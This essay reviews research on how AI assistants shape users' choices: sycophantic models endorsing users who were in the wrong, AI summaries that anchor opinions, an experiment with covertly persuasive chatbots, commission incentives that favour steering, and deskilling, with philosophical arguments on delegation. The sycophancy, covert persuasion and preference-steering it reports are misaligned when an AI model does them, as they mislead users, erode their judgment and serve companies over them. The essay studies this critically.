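The researchers first tested 11 models on requests for personal advice and on descriptions of bad behaviour. On average, the models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than people did. One set of requests came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers picked 2,000 posts in which the community had decided the writer was in the wrong. The models still endorsed the writer's actions in 51% of them.

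The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight rounds with an AI that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. Those with the endorsing AI felt 25% more in the right than the others and were 10% less willing to apologise or take other steps to repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where people imagined being in a conflict and read a single reply.

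Flattering replies affected people's judgment about as much when the researchers attributed them to an AI as when they attributed them to a person, even though participants rated the AI's advice as less trustworthy. A warm tone made no significant difference either. Participants often described the flattering AI as objective or fair. Flattering replies may have had this effect partly because they mentioned the other person's point of view less often.

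These results are about as strong as single-session evidence gets, but they have an important gap in that they lack a neutral comparison. The endorsing AI was always compared with a disapproving one, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from flattery and how much from criticism. In the live chats, nobody could check who had been in the wrong, so the endorsing AI was presumably right some of the time. The main measures were also of people's intentions, not their later behavior.

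People also rated the flattering AI's replies as better, trusted it more, and were 13% more likely to say they would come back. Because the person rating the conversation has just been told she did nothing wrong, training on ratings or return visits would favour flattery. Cheng and colleagues argue that training has probably had this effect already.

If the assistant remembers past conversations, the effect could carry over into later ones. Suppose Nora mentions that Sam seemed hurt by her refusal, and the assistant replies that she was right to protect her evening. If she agrees, the assistant may store that she feels comfortable saying no to Sam and use that when drafting her next refusal.

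### Who gets the first word

A suggestion can also influence a choice simply by coming first. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied this in *First Impressions*, using the AI summaries of customer reviews that Amazon shows on its product pages. They asked 278 people to imagine buying a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags for a friend. Participants read the product description, then either the AI summary or four customer reviews, then the other. After each step, they rated the product and their likelihood of buying it on five-point scales. The researchers had edited the summaries to be clearly positive or clearly negative, so they sometimes conflicted with the reviews.

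The AI summary moved people's attitudes by about 0.9 points when it came before the customer reviews and by about 0.4 when it came after. The reviews had about the same influence in either position, so the order effect isn't just due to people having less left to learn at the second step. When the two sources disagreed, people sided more with the reviews. They also consistently ranked the reviews as more helpful, even when the summary had influenced them more.

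Negative summaries had much more influence than positive ones. This may be partly because the seller's description had already made a good impression, which left more room for ratings to fall than to rise.

The experiment used imaginary purchases of dull products such as garbage bags, and people's opinions of these are probably easy to change. It also measured beliefs about a product, whereas Nora's taste for takeaway changed. Changes in belief and taste can both matter in the loop, because a purchase prompted by a belief is also recorded.

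Encouragingly, people who read the reviews after the summary did correct their first impression. An always-present assistant makes that correction less likely. It usually speaks before its user has looked at anything else, as it did with Sam's invitation, and much of its appeal is that the user doesn't have to read the original.

### Covert argument over eight weeks

Perhaps the most common fear about assistants is that one could slowly change its user's mind with small remarks the user never notices. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three chatbots for eight weeks. The first covertly argued against the person's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The other two were ordinary chatbots, but users of one had a single openly persuasive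 conversation at the end.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, which corresponds to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. A single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

This is good evidence against the strongest version of the fear, that hidden remarks in ordinary chats could gradually transform people's political views. If they could, eight weeks should have shifted those views by more than 1 point. Even if the effect kept growing at the same rate, which nobody has shown, it would take about three years to match the effect of one open conversation.

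Two studies give no reason to think that hiding an argument weakens it. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), telling people that a chatbot intended to persuade them made it less persuasive on all 60 British policy issues tested. *Just the Facts* (2026) found that such a warning made no detectable difference when an AI argued against conspiracy beliefs. The hidden argument more likely had a small effect because few people often discuss economic policy with a chatbot, and those who do probably have some other task in mind, whereas everyone in the open conversation was shown the whole argument.

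Velez and colleagues similarly conclude that survey experiments overstate the danger, since a chatbot can't force anyone to sit through an argument. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the large effects found in studies haven't shown up in the real world. These arguments are slightly weaker for an always-present assistant, because it can raise a subject itself. But its user can still ignore it, and would easily notice political arguments among calendar reminders.

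### Is politics a fair guide to everyday choices?

Hidden steering might affect dinner choices more than political opinions. People hear about politics from many sources, but an assistant may be Nora's only source of advice on what to eat tonight. She also chooses dinner every day. And the covert chatbot had to argue against an opinion the person already held, while an assistant that steers Nora towards takeaway only has to overcome a difference of 1 point.

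The assistant also doesn't need to argue. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which gets around their reasoning by deceiving them. The takeaway suggestions don't fit either category well because they contain neither reasons nor lies. They are more like a feed's selection of posts. Switching on X's algorithm moved an overall index of political attitudes by 0.12 standard deviations in seven weeks, more than three times the effect of hidden arguments over eight weeks. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different questions and people, but it suggests that the choice of options deserves at least as much attention as hidden arguments.

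A few studies cover less political subjects. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes one in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening, with a language model that always argued for the opposite side. Some participants thought they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to convince a machine.

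Conversation can also change what people do. As Tadepalli notes, the AI models in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) also got people to give more real money to charity. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 233 people on decisions about purchases and personal conflicts and found that people were susceptible to manipulation by AI. *Whale You Go Green?* (2026) reviews earlier research, which found that people rarely detect manipulative turns in a conversation but are less likely to comply if warned at the right moment.

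All of these were short, deliberate attempts at influence, so they can't show what happens over months of ordinary suggestions. People also get more direct feedback on many everyday choices than voters get on their opinions about economic policy. Nora will find out within an hour whether she enjoyed her dinner, and her bank balance will eventually show what the takeaways cost. So the covert persuasion experiment could understate the risk for some everyday choices and overstate it for others. The most worrying choices are probably those that come up often, where the person has only a weak preference and a bad result is hard to notice, as with declining invitations.

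### What the company earns

In the dinner example, the assistant's score depends only on Nora's satisfaction. But the company that trains the assistant also has to make money, and each way of making money rewards different suggestions.

Meta plans to take a cut of purchases made through Muse. Suppose Nora's assistant earned a commission on takeaway, but not on cooking what she already has in the fridge, and the company let the commission add 2 points to the score. Takeaway would then score 7 on the first evening, compared with 6 for cooking. Without the commission, only an assistant that planned at least five evenings ahead gained from steering her, but now even one that considers a single evening at a time would suggest takeaway. After three evenings, Nora would value takeaway at 8, so the assistant would keep suggesting it even if the company dropped the commission.

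A commission also favours buying something over buying nothing. It gives the company a reason to have its assistant point out that Nora's coat is worn out, and less reason to have it mention that a tailor could mend the coat or that she owns another. Most such suggestions will be helpful, and the commission also gives the company a reason to make purchases go smoothly, but its interests conflict with Nora's when the best advice is to buy nothing.

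Subscriptions are safer in some ways. A company that charges $20 a month, as OpenAI does for the cheapest plan that includes a dot, earns nothing extra when Nora orders a takeaway. It also has some reason not to encourage pointless use, because it pays for the computing power each task uses. But Nora decides whether to renew at the end of the month, and by her tastes then, steering is worth 80 and leaving her alone is worth 60. A subscription also rewards the company for anything that makes her reluctant to leave, whether that is excellent help, flattery, or no longer planning her own week.

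Advertisers pay for attention and placement. X's algorithm shows what selecting for attention can look like. The posts it chose had several times as many likes as those in the chronological feed, and people who switched to it were less likely to cut down on X. An assistant that proposes only one or two products could sell the first suggestion, which would be more valuable than a place in a feed. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which leading language models were quite capable of steering shoppers towards sponsored products. Muse currently has no advertising.

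A company can choose not to act on any of these incentives. It could leave commissions out of the training score or show Nora what it earns from each suggestion. It also risks losing its reputation and its users if people feel cheated. That pressure worked to some extent against clickbait, because people noticed that the videos were disappointing. It works less well when a system has changed what people want, because they are then satisfied with its suggestions and, like Nora after ten evenings, would say it knows exactly what they like.

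## What continued help does to the ability to decide

After months of having her assistant suggest takeaways and draft refusals to invitations, Nora may be satisfied with it, but that doesn't show how she would manage without it. Suppose the service fails for a week while the invitations keep coming. She might make worse decisions than she used to, give up sooner, or trust herself less. Or she might do fine, then go back to asking the assistant first once it returns.

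People often call all of this "deskilling", but it covers four different changes, and each needs its own evidence.

| Change | What it would mean for Nora | What would show it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lost skill | She tries as hard as before but decides worse | Her unaided decisions are worse than her own earlier ones, although she puts in the same effort |
| Lost persistence | She could work it out but stops trying | She abandons or rushes decisions that she is able to make |
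| Lost confidence | She decides as well as ever but doubts the result | Her rating of her own ability falls while her decisions stay as good |
| Changed habit of asking | She consults the assistant before thinking | With the assistant available, she asks earlier, and about matters she used to settle herself |

Identifying each change also requires a measurement from before Nora had the assistant, or a comparison with similar people who never had one. Otherwise, someone who got an assistant because she had always found decisions hard will look as if the assistant harmed her. Losing a skill is also different from never acquiring it. A 40-year-old who hands over her weekly planning may get rusty, while an 18-year-old who does the same may never learn to plan a week.

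### Giving up sooner

The best evidence is about persistence. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. In two, participants solved fraction problems such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. In the third, they read pairs of short texts and chose how the author of one would respond to the other.

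Some participants could consult GPT-5 in a sidebar. In the fraction experiments it already had the problem and the solution, so typing "answer?" was enough to get the answer. The others worked alone. After 5 to 12 problems, the researchers removed the AI without warning, and everyone did the same three final problems unaided. The session took about 10 to 15 minutes. People could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers, so the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

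People given the AI did better while they had it, but worse than the others once it was taken away. The table gives the results for the three final problems.

| Experiment | Solved after AI help | Solved without ever having AI | Skipped after AI help | Skipped without ever having AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
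| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

All the differences are statistically significant except the difference in skipping in the second fraction experiment. Skipped problems counted as unsolved, so skipping explains part of the fall in performance. But people who had used AI also made more mistakes on the problems they attempted. In the first fraction experiment, they got about 71% of those problems right, compared with 83% for people who had not used AI.

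That experiment probably exaggerates the effect. To check that everyone could do basic fractions, Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could pass by copying the AI's answers. This check and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, so more weak solvers stayed in the AI group. In the second experiment, they tested everyone before the AI was available, and the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6.

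It's also unclear whether anyone lost a skill. One of the three final fraction problems had already come up earlier in the session, so people who had worked it out by hand had an advantage over people who had copied the answer. The AI group may only have missed some practice. People who mainly asked for answers did score 11 points lower on the final problems than on their own pretest, but the pretest had only one-step problems, and two of the three final problems were harder.

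How people used the AI seemed to matter a lot. In the second fraction experiment, 61% of those with AI said they had mainly asked it for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%. The 27% who had mainly asked for hints or clarifications solved 76% and skipped 5%, about the same as people who never had AI.

People chose for themselves what to ask for, so these results don't show that hints are harmless. The remaining 37 people said they hadn't used the AI at all, and they solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% for people who never had access to it. Both groups had practised alone, so the AI can hardly explain that difference. People who turn down easy answers may be more able or more determined in ways that three simple pretest problems didn't pick up. The same could be true of those who asked for hints.

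Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why help might reduce persistence. Quick answers may change people's sense of how long a task should take, so that working alone feels harder. And people who rarely work alone don't find out what they can do. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiments tested neither. They also measured persistence immediately after the AI was taken away, so the effect could be gone an hour later. Participants faced no penalty for skipping, and some may have skipped because they were annoyed at losing a useful tool.

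### Lost skill or lost attention

Colonoscopy provides evidence about how months of AI use affect a skill with serious consequences. During the procedure, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The system switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so doctors still did some examinations without it.

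Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 22.4% of these unaided examinations. Each of the 19 doctors had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The fall suggests that the doctors had got worse at spotting adenomas, but the AI wasn't the only thing that changed between the two periods compared. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned that the heavier workload might be responsible (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they couldn't adjust for every difference between the periods.

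Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, compared with 28.4% before they had any AI. The AI may have only partly made up for a loss of skill, or something else, such as workload, may have lowered detection rates after AI was introduced, whether or not doctors used it in a given examination.

A trial in Norway found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

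| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. Six of the 13 doctors found polyps less often afterwards, five more often, and two about as often. The trial could still have missed a modest loss, because some of the less experienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase and ordinary learning over nearly two years could have hidden a decline.

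The Polish and Norwegian results may be compatible. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The Polish result may therefore reflect a temporary lapse that ends once the AI is gone for good. This would fit what Budzyń and colleagues suggest, that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and focused without it, which is closer to losing persistence than losing skill. Someone with an always-present assistant is in much the same position as the Polish doctors, since she goes without it only now and then.

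The Polish study gets a lot of attention partly because there is so little other evidence. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) looked for direct evidence that clinicians lose skills after using AI and found only this study.

### What satellite navigation does to a sense of direction

People have relied on GPS much longer than on chatbots, and it gives advice several times a minute. For *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (2020), Dahmani and Bohbot used virtual mazes to test 50 regular drivers in Montreal. In one maze, the drivers learned which of 12 paths led to hidden objects. The researchers then showed them the paths in new pairs. Drivers who had memorised a rule like "go left at the pyramids" made mistakes, while those who knew where each path lay in relation to the landmarks could still find the objects.

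Dahmani and Bohbot found that drivers with more lifetime hours of GPS use had worse spatial memory when they had to find their own way. Thirteen of the drivers came back about three years later, and those who had used GPS more in the meantime had declined more steeply in spatial memory. The heavier users hadn't rated their sense of direction as poor, so Dahmani and Bohbot argue that GPS use caused the decline, rather than a poor sense of direction leading people to use GPS.

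Thirteen people is a very small group to base this on, and the unplanned follow-up included only those the researchers could still reach. The drivers also had to estimate years of GPS use from memory. Because they chose how much to use GPS, something else about their lives could explain both the use and the decline.

Larger bodies of evidence are less alarming. *GPS use and navigation ability* (Miola, Muffato and colleagues, 2024) combined the available studies and found that GPS use was associated with poorer knowledge of one's surroundings and a poorer sense of direction, but had only a limited link with actually finding the way. It rated 69% of the studies as having a moderate to high risk of bias. *Video gaming, but not reliance on GPS, is associated with spatial navigation* (Yavuz, He and colleagues, 2024) found no association between relying on GPS and how well people navigate. GPS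 probably does keep people from learning the routes they drive with it, but the evidence that it damages their general ability to navigate is weak.

### Confidence and the habit of asking

Some GPS research suggests that people can be less confident in a skill without being worse at it. *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers* (2025) found that healthy older people who depended more on GPS rated their sense of direction lower but didn't do worse on objective navigation tests. The researchers think that people may turn to GPS because they lack confidence. Relying on GPS could also reduce confidence, since a driver who never finds her own way gets no proof that she can. Studies reviewed in *How is GPS used?* (2024) also link dependence on GPS with anxiety about getting lost and with less exploring, but they don't settle which comes first.

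Young adults who use chatbots describe a similar gap between confidence and ability. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) surveyed 290 people in the United States aged 18 to 25 who used AI chatbots at least once a week, and 74 agreed that they felt dependent on chatbots. One said they felt almost helpless without a chatbot, even though they knew they could learn new things without it. But others thought they had lost ability, including a programmer whose coding skills had begun to fade as they spent more time reviewing code than writing it.

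The people who felt dependent on AI reported handing over three kinds of work. The first was learning. Several students said they used AI to get through assignments even though they knew they weren't learning from them. The second was making decisions, from where to eat to choices about work and health, and one person felt the need to talk to a chatbot before making any decision. The third was emotional and social work, such as sorting out their feelings, comforting a friend, or deciding how to handle a relationship.

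These accounts are the closest thing here to evidence that people's habits of asking for help have changed. One participant said that AI was the first thing they thought of when they had a question. People who felt dependent typically used chatbots several times a day, while the others used them several times a week. Session length didn't clearly distinguish the two groups, which suggests that frequency of use matters more. Frequency is harder to observe with an always-present assistant, because its user can rely on it all day without opening it.

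Milton and colleagues asked people about dependence, so it isn't surprising that participants described it. The researchers didn't measure participants' abilities or check how they had made decisions before. The people who called themselves dependent also tended to disagree with the statements in existing questionnaires on AI dependence, so the word may mean something milder to them than it does to clinicians. Chat histories are better evidence of a habit, and the 52 people whose messages Cheng and colleagues analysed handed over a growing share of judgments over the years. But those histories don't show which questions people settled without asking an AI.

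### Two weeks without ChatGPT

Taking an assistant away is an obvious way to find out what it has changed. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked AI sites and detected messages participants sent to ChatGPT from other devices. The researchers asked participants about loneliness, mood, well-being, social contact and working time.

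The two-week group became slightly less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations, and had more in-person contact, by 0.18. Their mood, general well-being and working time didn't change significantly. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after the experiment, when people could use AI again.

The experiment provides almost no evidence about deciding, because it didn't measure how people made decisions, how long they thought, or whether they were happy with their choices. Its closest measures were of whether people felt competent and autonomous. The two-week group scored 0.18 standard deviations higher on both at the follow-up. But feeling autonomous isn't the same as deliberating, and the differences weren't significant at the end of the two weeks without AI, when one would most expect them. The follow-up was also missing 183 of the 625 participants.

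Participants had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded the people who would have found it hardest. Of those in the two-week group who finished the final survey, 19% had broken the rule at some point. Both factors could have made the effects look smaller than they would be for a typical heavy user.

Some participants replaced the AI with other people, for example by asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues. That matters for any test of this kind, because if Nora's assistant stopped working, she might ask her sister whether to have dinner with Sam. That could be good for her and her sister, but it wouldn't show that she had gone back to deciding for herself.

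### Help that teaches, and skills that few people miss

Help can also improve people's own abilities. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI detection did better in their later colonoscopies than those with conventional training. There were only six doctors, so differences in talent could explain the result. Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection rates without AI didn't decline after doctors started using it. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas even improved faster. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this a reassuring signal, though doctors may improve over three years anyway.

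AI may teach in these cases because the doctor can look at each marked spot and learn to recognise what she would have missed. Nora learns much less from a finished refusal because it doesn't show how the decision was weighed. Schoolwork seems to follow the same pattern. Liu and colleagues describe a study by Bastani and colleagues in which high school students who practised maths with GPT-4 did worse later without it, though a version designed to act as a tutor partly avoided the harm.

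Even when people lose a skill, they may not miss it. Calculators have left many adults unable to do long division, and phones have left them unable to recite their friends' numbers. Few seem worse off, because the tools are nearly always within reach, are rarely wrong, and free up time for other things. People have worried about new tools many times, so anyone who predicts serious harm from assistants should explain why they will differ from earlier tools.

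A reasonable explanation, though not a research finding, is that assistants can take over more of a decision than older tools do. A calculator replaces one narrow skill, and its user still decides what to calculate and what to do with the result. GPS finds the route, but the driver picks the destination. Nora's assistant took over most of the steps in deciding about Sam's dinner. To check the result, she would need the ability she had stopped using. Older tools may also have been less harmless than they seem, since a slow loss that affects nearly everyone leaves few unaffected people to compare with.

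### From fractions to one's own life

Fraction problems and reading tests are poor stand-ins for decisions about one's own life. Unlike Nora's decision about Sam's dinner, they have right answers, and people get better at them by practising a method. Nora is good at such decisions largely because she knows herself, her friends, and how similar evenings have turned out. A 6-point fall on fraction problems can't be used to estimate how much worse she would choose.

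The colonoscopy and navigation studies use more realistic tasks, but these tasks also have correct answers that don't depend on what the person wants. An adenoma is there whether or not the doctor sees it, and a path either leads to the object or doesn't. The studies can therefore show whether people become less attentive or forget how to do something, but not whether they lose touch with what they want.

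The result about persistence applies best to everyday decisions, because working out a fraction and thinking about an invitation both require a person to tolerate not knowing the answer for a while. After months of getting drafts within seconds, Nora may start to feel that ten minutes spent wondering about Sam is a waste of time. But she cares about Sam, whereas the participants had little reason to care about fractions, and people scrutinised the chatbot's answers more when Shaw and Nave gave them rewards and feedback. So the effect could be much weaker for decisions that matter to her. It seems more likely to show up in small ones, such as what to eat or whether to go out on a Thursday, where giving up has little immediate consequence and the assistant's suggestion is already on the screen.

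## When handing over a decision is a loss

If Nora stops thinking about what to do on Thursday evenings, she may not have lost anything worth keeping, just as she may lose nothing by not thinking about how her boiler works. Whether handing over the decision is a loss depends partly on how her evenings turn out and partly on what people gain from deciding for themselves.

### The case for delegating

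People hand over decisions all the time, mostly to their benefit. A patient takes the antibiotic her doctor prescribes, one spouse lets the other pick the holiday, and most people eat the same breakfast they ate yesterday. Someone who deliberated about everything would run her life badly, because attention is limited. Spending five minutes on each of 40 small decisions a day, for example, would take three hours and twenty minutes.

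Good advice has also long been a privilege of the rich. In the comments on *sadly the whispering earring*, a blog post about using Anthropic's Claude as a personal coach, one reader points out that rich people already employ coaches, managers and assistants, and doubts that using an AI instead is worse. In *The social consequences of AI delegation*, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) mostly worry about delegation, but they accept that AI advice can improve poor decisions and help people who can't find or afford a professional. Without an assistant, those people may have to guess.

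They also see a difference between human and AI advisers. A patient usually leaves only part of a decision to her doctor, can argue with him, and can hold him to account. An AI may supply the whole answer, for reasons its user can't inspect, and perhaps no one is liable if it is wrong. This is a good objection to current arrangements but a weaker one to delegation itself, since the law could make companies liable.

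In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asks how anyone could be justified in subjecting their will to another's. His main answer, the influential normal justification thesis, is that an authority is legitimate for a person if she would act better on the reasons that already apply to her by trying to follow it than by trying to work those reasons out herself. For example, a hiker who wants to get down a mountain alive is more likely to do so with a guide. If she overruled the guide whenever they disagreed, she would lose most of the benefit, because those are the cases in which the guide knows something she doesn't. Raz therefore holds that an authority's instruction replaces a person's own weighing of the reasons.

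Raz was writing about authorities that impose duties, such as governments, whereas an assistant only advises. But his thesis also works as a test of delegation, and the result depends on the subject. Nora's assistant may pass it on train times, for example, but fail on her moods.

Raz's second condition matters even more here. *The Service Conception*, an article on his theory, explains that the subject must be one where acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for oneself. So even this argument for deferring allows that people should make some decisions themselves, even when deferring would lead to better ones. Whom to marry is an obvious candidate. Two people could accept Raz's theory and still disagree about whether decisions about dinner with a friend also qualify.

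### The case for deciding oneself

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued against letting other people choose one's plan of life, and he gave three reasons not to follow custom blindly. Other people's experience may be too narrow, or they may have misread it. Their conclusions may be right in general but wrong for a particular person. And someone who follows a good and suitable custom only because it is the custom makes no choice, so he gets no practice in judging or in wanting things. Mill thought that mental and moral powers, like muscles, "are improved only by being used".

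A good assistant could overcome the first two objections, since it can draw on many people's experience and fit its advice to one user. The third applies however good the assistant is, and may apply more to a better one, because the user has less reason to step in. It is partly an empirical objection, and the evidence so far is stronger that people lose persistence than that they lose skill.

Mill also made an argument that no experiment could settle. He granted that someone might be guided along a good path without using any judgment, but asked what such a person would be worth as a human being. He thought it would be a loss to exchange people for machines in human form, even if the machines could build houses and fight battles. This won't convince anyone who cares only about how well lives go, and ranking people by how much they deliberate is unattractive. His worry about desires is more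 persuasive. He wrote that people who always ask what is usual stop having any inclination except for what is usual. An assistant meant to serve Nora's wishes can do so only if she has wishes of her own.

But Mill thought it absurd to live as if nobody had learned anything before, and he treated relying on advice as a matter of degree.

The philosophers Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin later understood autonomy in terms of how people relate to their own desires. Frankfurt distinguished a first-order desire, such as wanting a cigarette, from a second-order one, such as wanting not to be moved by that craving. A smoker who has both desires and keeps smoking is acting on a desire he doesn't identify with. For Dworkin, autonomy is the capacity to reflect on one's desires and either accept them or try to change them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and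 Political Philosophy*, he also distinguished autonomy, which concerns a person's condition more generally, from freedom, which concerns particular acts.

These accounts allow more delegation than Mill's. Nora can give up many choices and remain autonomous, as long as she has thought about the arrangement and accepts it. Her January rule about weeknight invitations would meet that standard, but accepting twenty drafts wouldn't, because she would never have asked herself whether she wanted to be someone who puts rest ahead of her friends.

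But the assistant may also have influenced what she accepts. After a year of quiet evenings, Nora might sincerely say that she is a homebody and glad to be one. A common fix is to ask whether she would still accept the desire if she knew how she came to have it. Suppose someone told her that she had grown used to staying in partly because declining an invitation took one tap, while accepting meant writing a new message. The preference would have a good claim to be her own if she didn't mind learning this, but not if she felt cheated.

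Some people think autonomy deserves respect even when it doesn't serve a person's interests. Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, gives the example of a patient who refuses life-sustaining treatment that would clearly be good for her. Respect for her autonomy is a strong reason for a doctor not to overrule her, but it gives her no reason to avoid asking the doctor to decide. Likewise, it rules out an assistant that acts against Nora's wishes, but doesn't settle which decisions she should willingly hand over.

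Responsibility gives her a more direct reason to make some decisions herself. If Sam asks why she didn't come, "my assistant thought I was tired" is a poor answer. She sent the message, so she has to answer for it, but she can't give her reasons because she never weighed any. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, argue that if a system has weakened someone's ability to decide, its makers should keep a share of the responsibility even after that person takes back control. That seems right for a doctor or a pilot who can no longer manage without the system, but it is less clear that it would satisfy Sam, who wants to know why she didn't come.

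### Advice that is always better

Real assistants make mistakes, and the companies that run them have their own interests, so it is hard to tell whether people object to delegation itself or only to bad advice. The blogger Scott Alexander (2012) removed that complication in "The Whispering Earring", a short story in *Clarity didn't work, trying mysterianism* about an earring that whispers advice to its wearer. The advice isn't always the best possible, but it is always better than what the wearer would have thought of, and it aims only at the wearer's own happiness. The earring first tells every new wearer to take it off. For those who keep it on, it starts with major decisions, moves on to bedtimes and breakfasts, and eventually dictates individual muscle movements. The wearers usually become rich and much loved, with large, happy families. After they die, the priests who prepare the bodies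 find that the neocortex, a part of the brain involved in reasoning, has wasted away.

One early reader saw no problem, since somebody was living a wonderful life and it didn't matter who. Scott Alexander replied by asking whether the reader would swallow a parasitic worm that eats your brain, absorbs your goals, and then lives much the same life as you would have, only better. Anyone who would refuse cares about being the person who lives the life, as well as about how it goes.

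*contra the usual interpretation of the whispering earring* defends the earring. Its author takes stimulants for ADHD, which help him do what he already wanted to, and he doesn't feel they make him any less himself. He adds that people already leave most of their behaviour to parts of the mind they can't observe, such as those that move their muscles when they pronounce a word. He reads the earring's first warning as close to informed consent.

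A commenter objected that if the chess champion Magnus Carlsen copied a chess program's moves, he would win more games but play less chess. The author answered that people who enjoy chess should play it, and people who only want to win should use the program. This exchange probably comes closest to an answer, which is that a person loses something by taking better advice when deciding is part of what they value. Nora is unlikely to value choosing a broadband tariff for its own sake, but thinking about whether to see Sam is part of being his friend, and even a perfect adviser can't do that for her.

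One reply is that if Nora's happiness depends on making some decisions herself, a perfect earring would keep quiet about them. A commenter on *sadly the whispering earring* similarly suggests that a good earring would help its wearer keep a sense of self if the wearer wanted one. The earring in the story already gives such advice, because it first tells people to remove it. In the story's records, everyone who disobeyed the earring regretted it, and every wearer disobeyed that first instruction. Taken literally, this means they all regretted keeping it on, so the story doesn't quite describe advice that leaves people better off in every way.

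The wearers' atrophied brains also make the earring too easy to reject, as another early reader complained. That reader imagined glasses that make good choices more appealing, so that salad tastes amazing and a swindler looks dishonest. The wearer can set the strength of the effect with a dial from 0 to 1. She would still feel in charge at any setting, and it is much harder to say what she would have lost than it is with the earring. Assistants that learn what their users find persuasive are more like the glasses than the earring.

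A third reader planned to wear the earring for a day or two each week, and to take it off for a month if it recommended something without a plausible rationale. The plan is sensible, but it only works if the wearer can still tell whether a rationale is plausible.

### A test for harmful preferences

Margondai and colleagues propose a test to separate harmful preferences for delegation from harmless ones, because liking an assistant isn't a sign of harm and treating it as one would be patronising. They use the term "preference inversion" only when a person prefers to go on delegating, can no longer do the task unaided to a given standard, and denies or plays down the loss. They call it rational delegation if the person could still do the task or sees accurately what she has given up.

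The test gives no reason to worry about the Tuesday when Nora declined Sam's dinner. One tap is little evidence of a settled preference, and she could still have decided for herself. After a year, she might be in any of several situations.

| Nora after a year | Prefers to delegate | Can still decide unaided | Sees what she has lost | Preference inversion? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uses the assistant to save time | Yes | Yes | Nothing to see | No |
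| Finds invitations hard to weigh now, and says so | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Finds them hard, but insists nothing has changed | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Wants to decide for herself again, but can't manage it | No | No | Yes | No |

The last row shows how narrow the test is, because the Nora it describes may be the worst off of the four. Margondai and colleagues treat her difficulty separately, as a barrier to taking back control.

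The test can also be too broad. Most people who have forgotten their friends' phone numbers would meet all three conditions, yet few people would say they had been harmed. The conditions don't show which abilities are worth keeping, so somebody has to judge that separately.

Invitations raise two more problems. The standard Nora would have to meet is unclear, because there is no right answer to compare hers with. She could also keep her ability but hardly ever use it, and lose Sam's friendship as Sam gradually stopped inviting her. The proposal is purely theoretical so far, and it still needs a workable way to measure ability against its standard.

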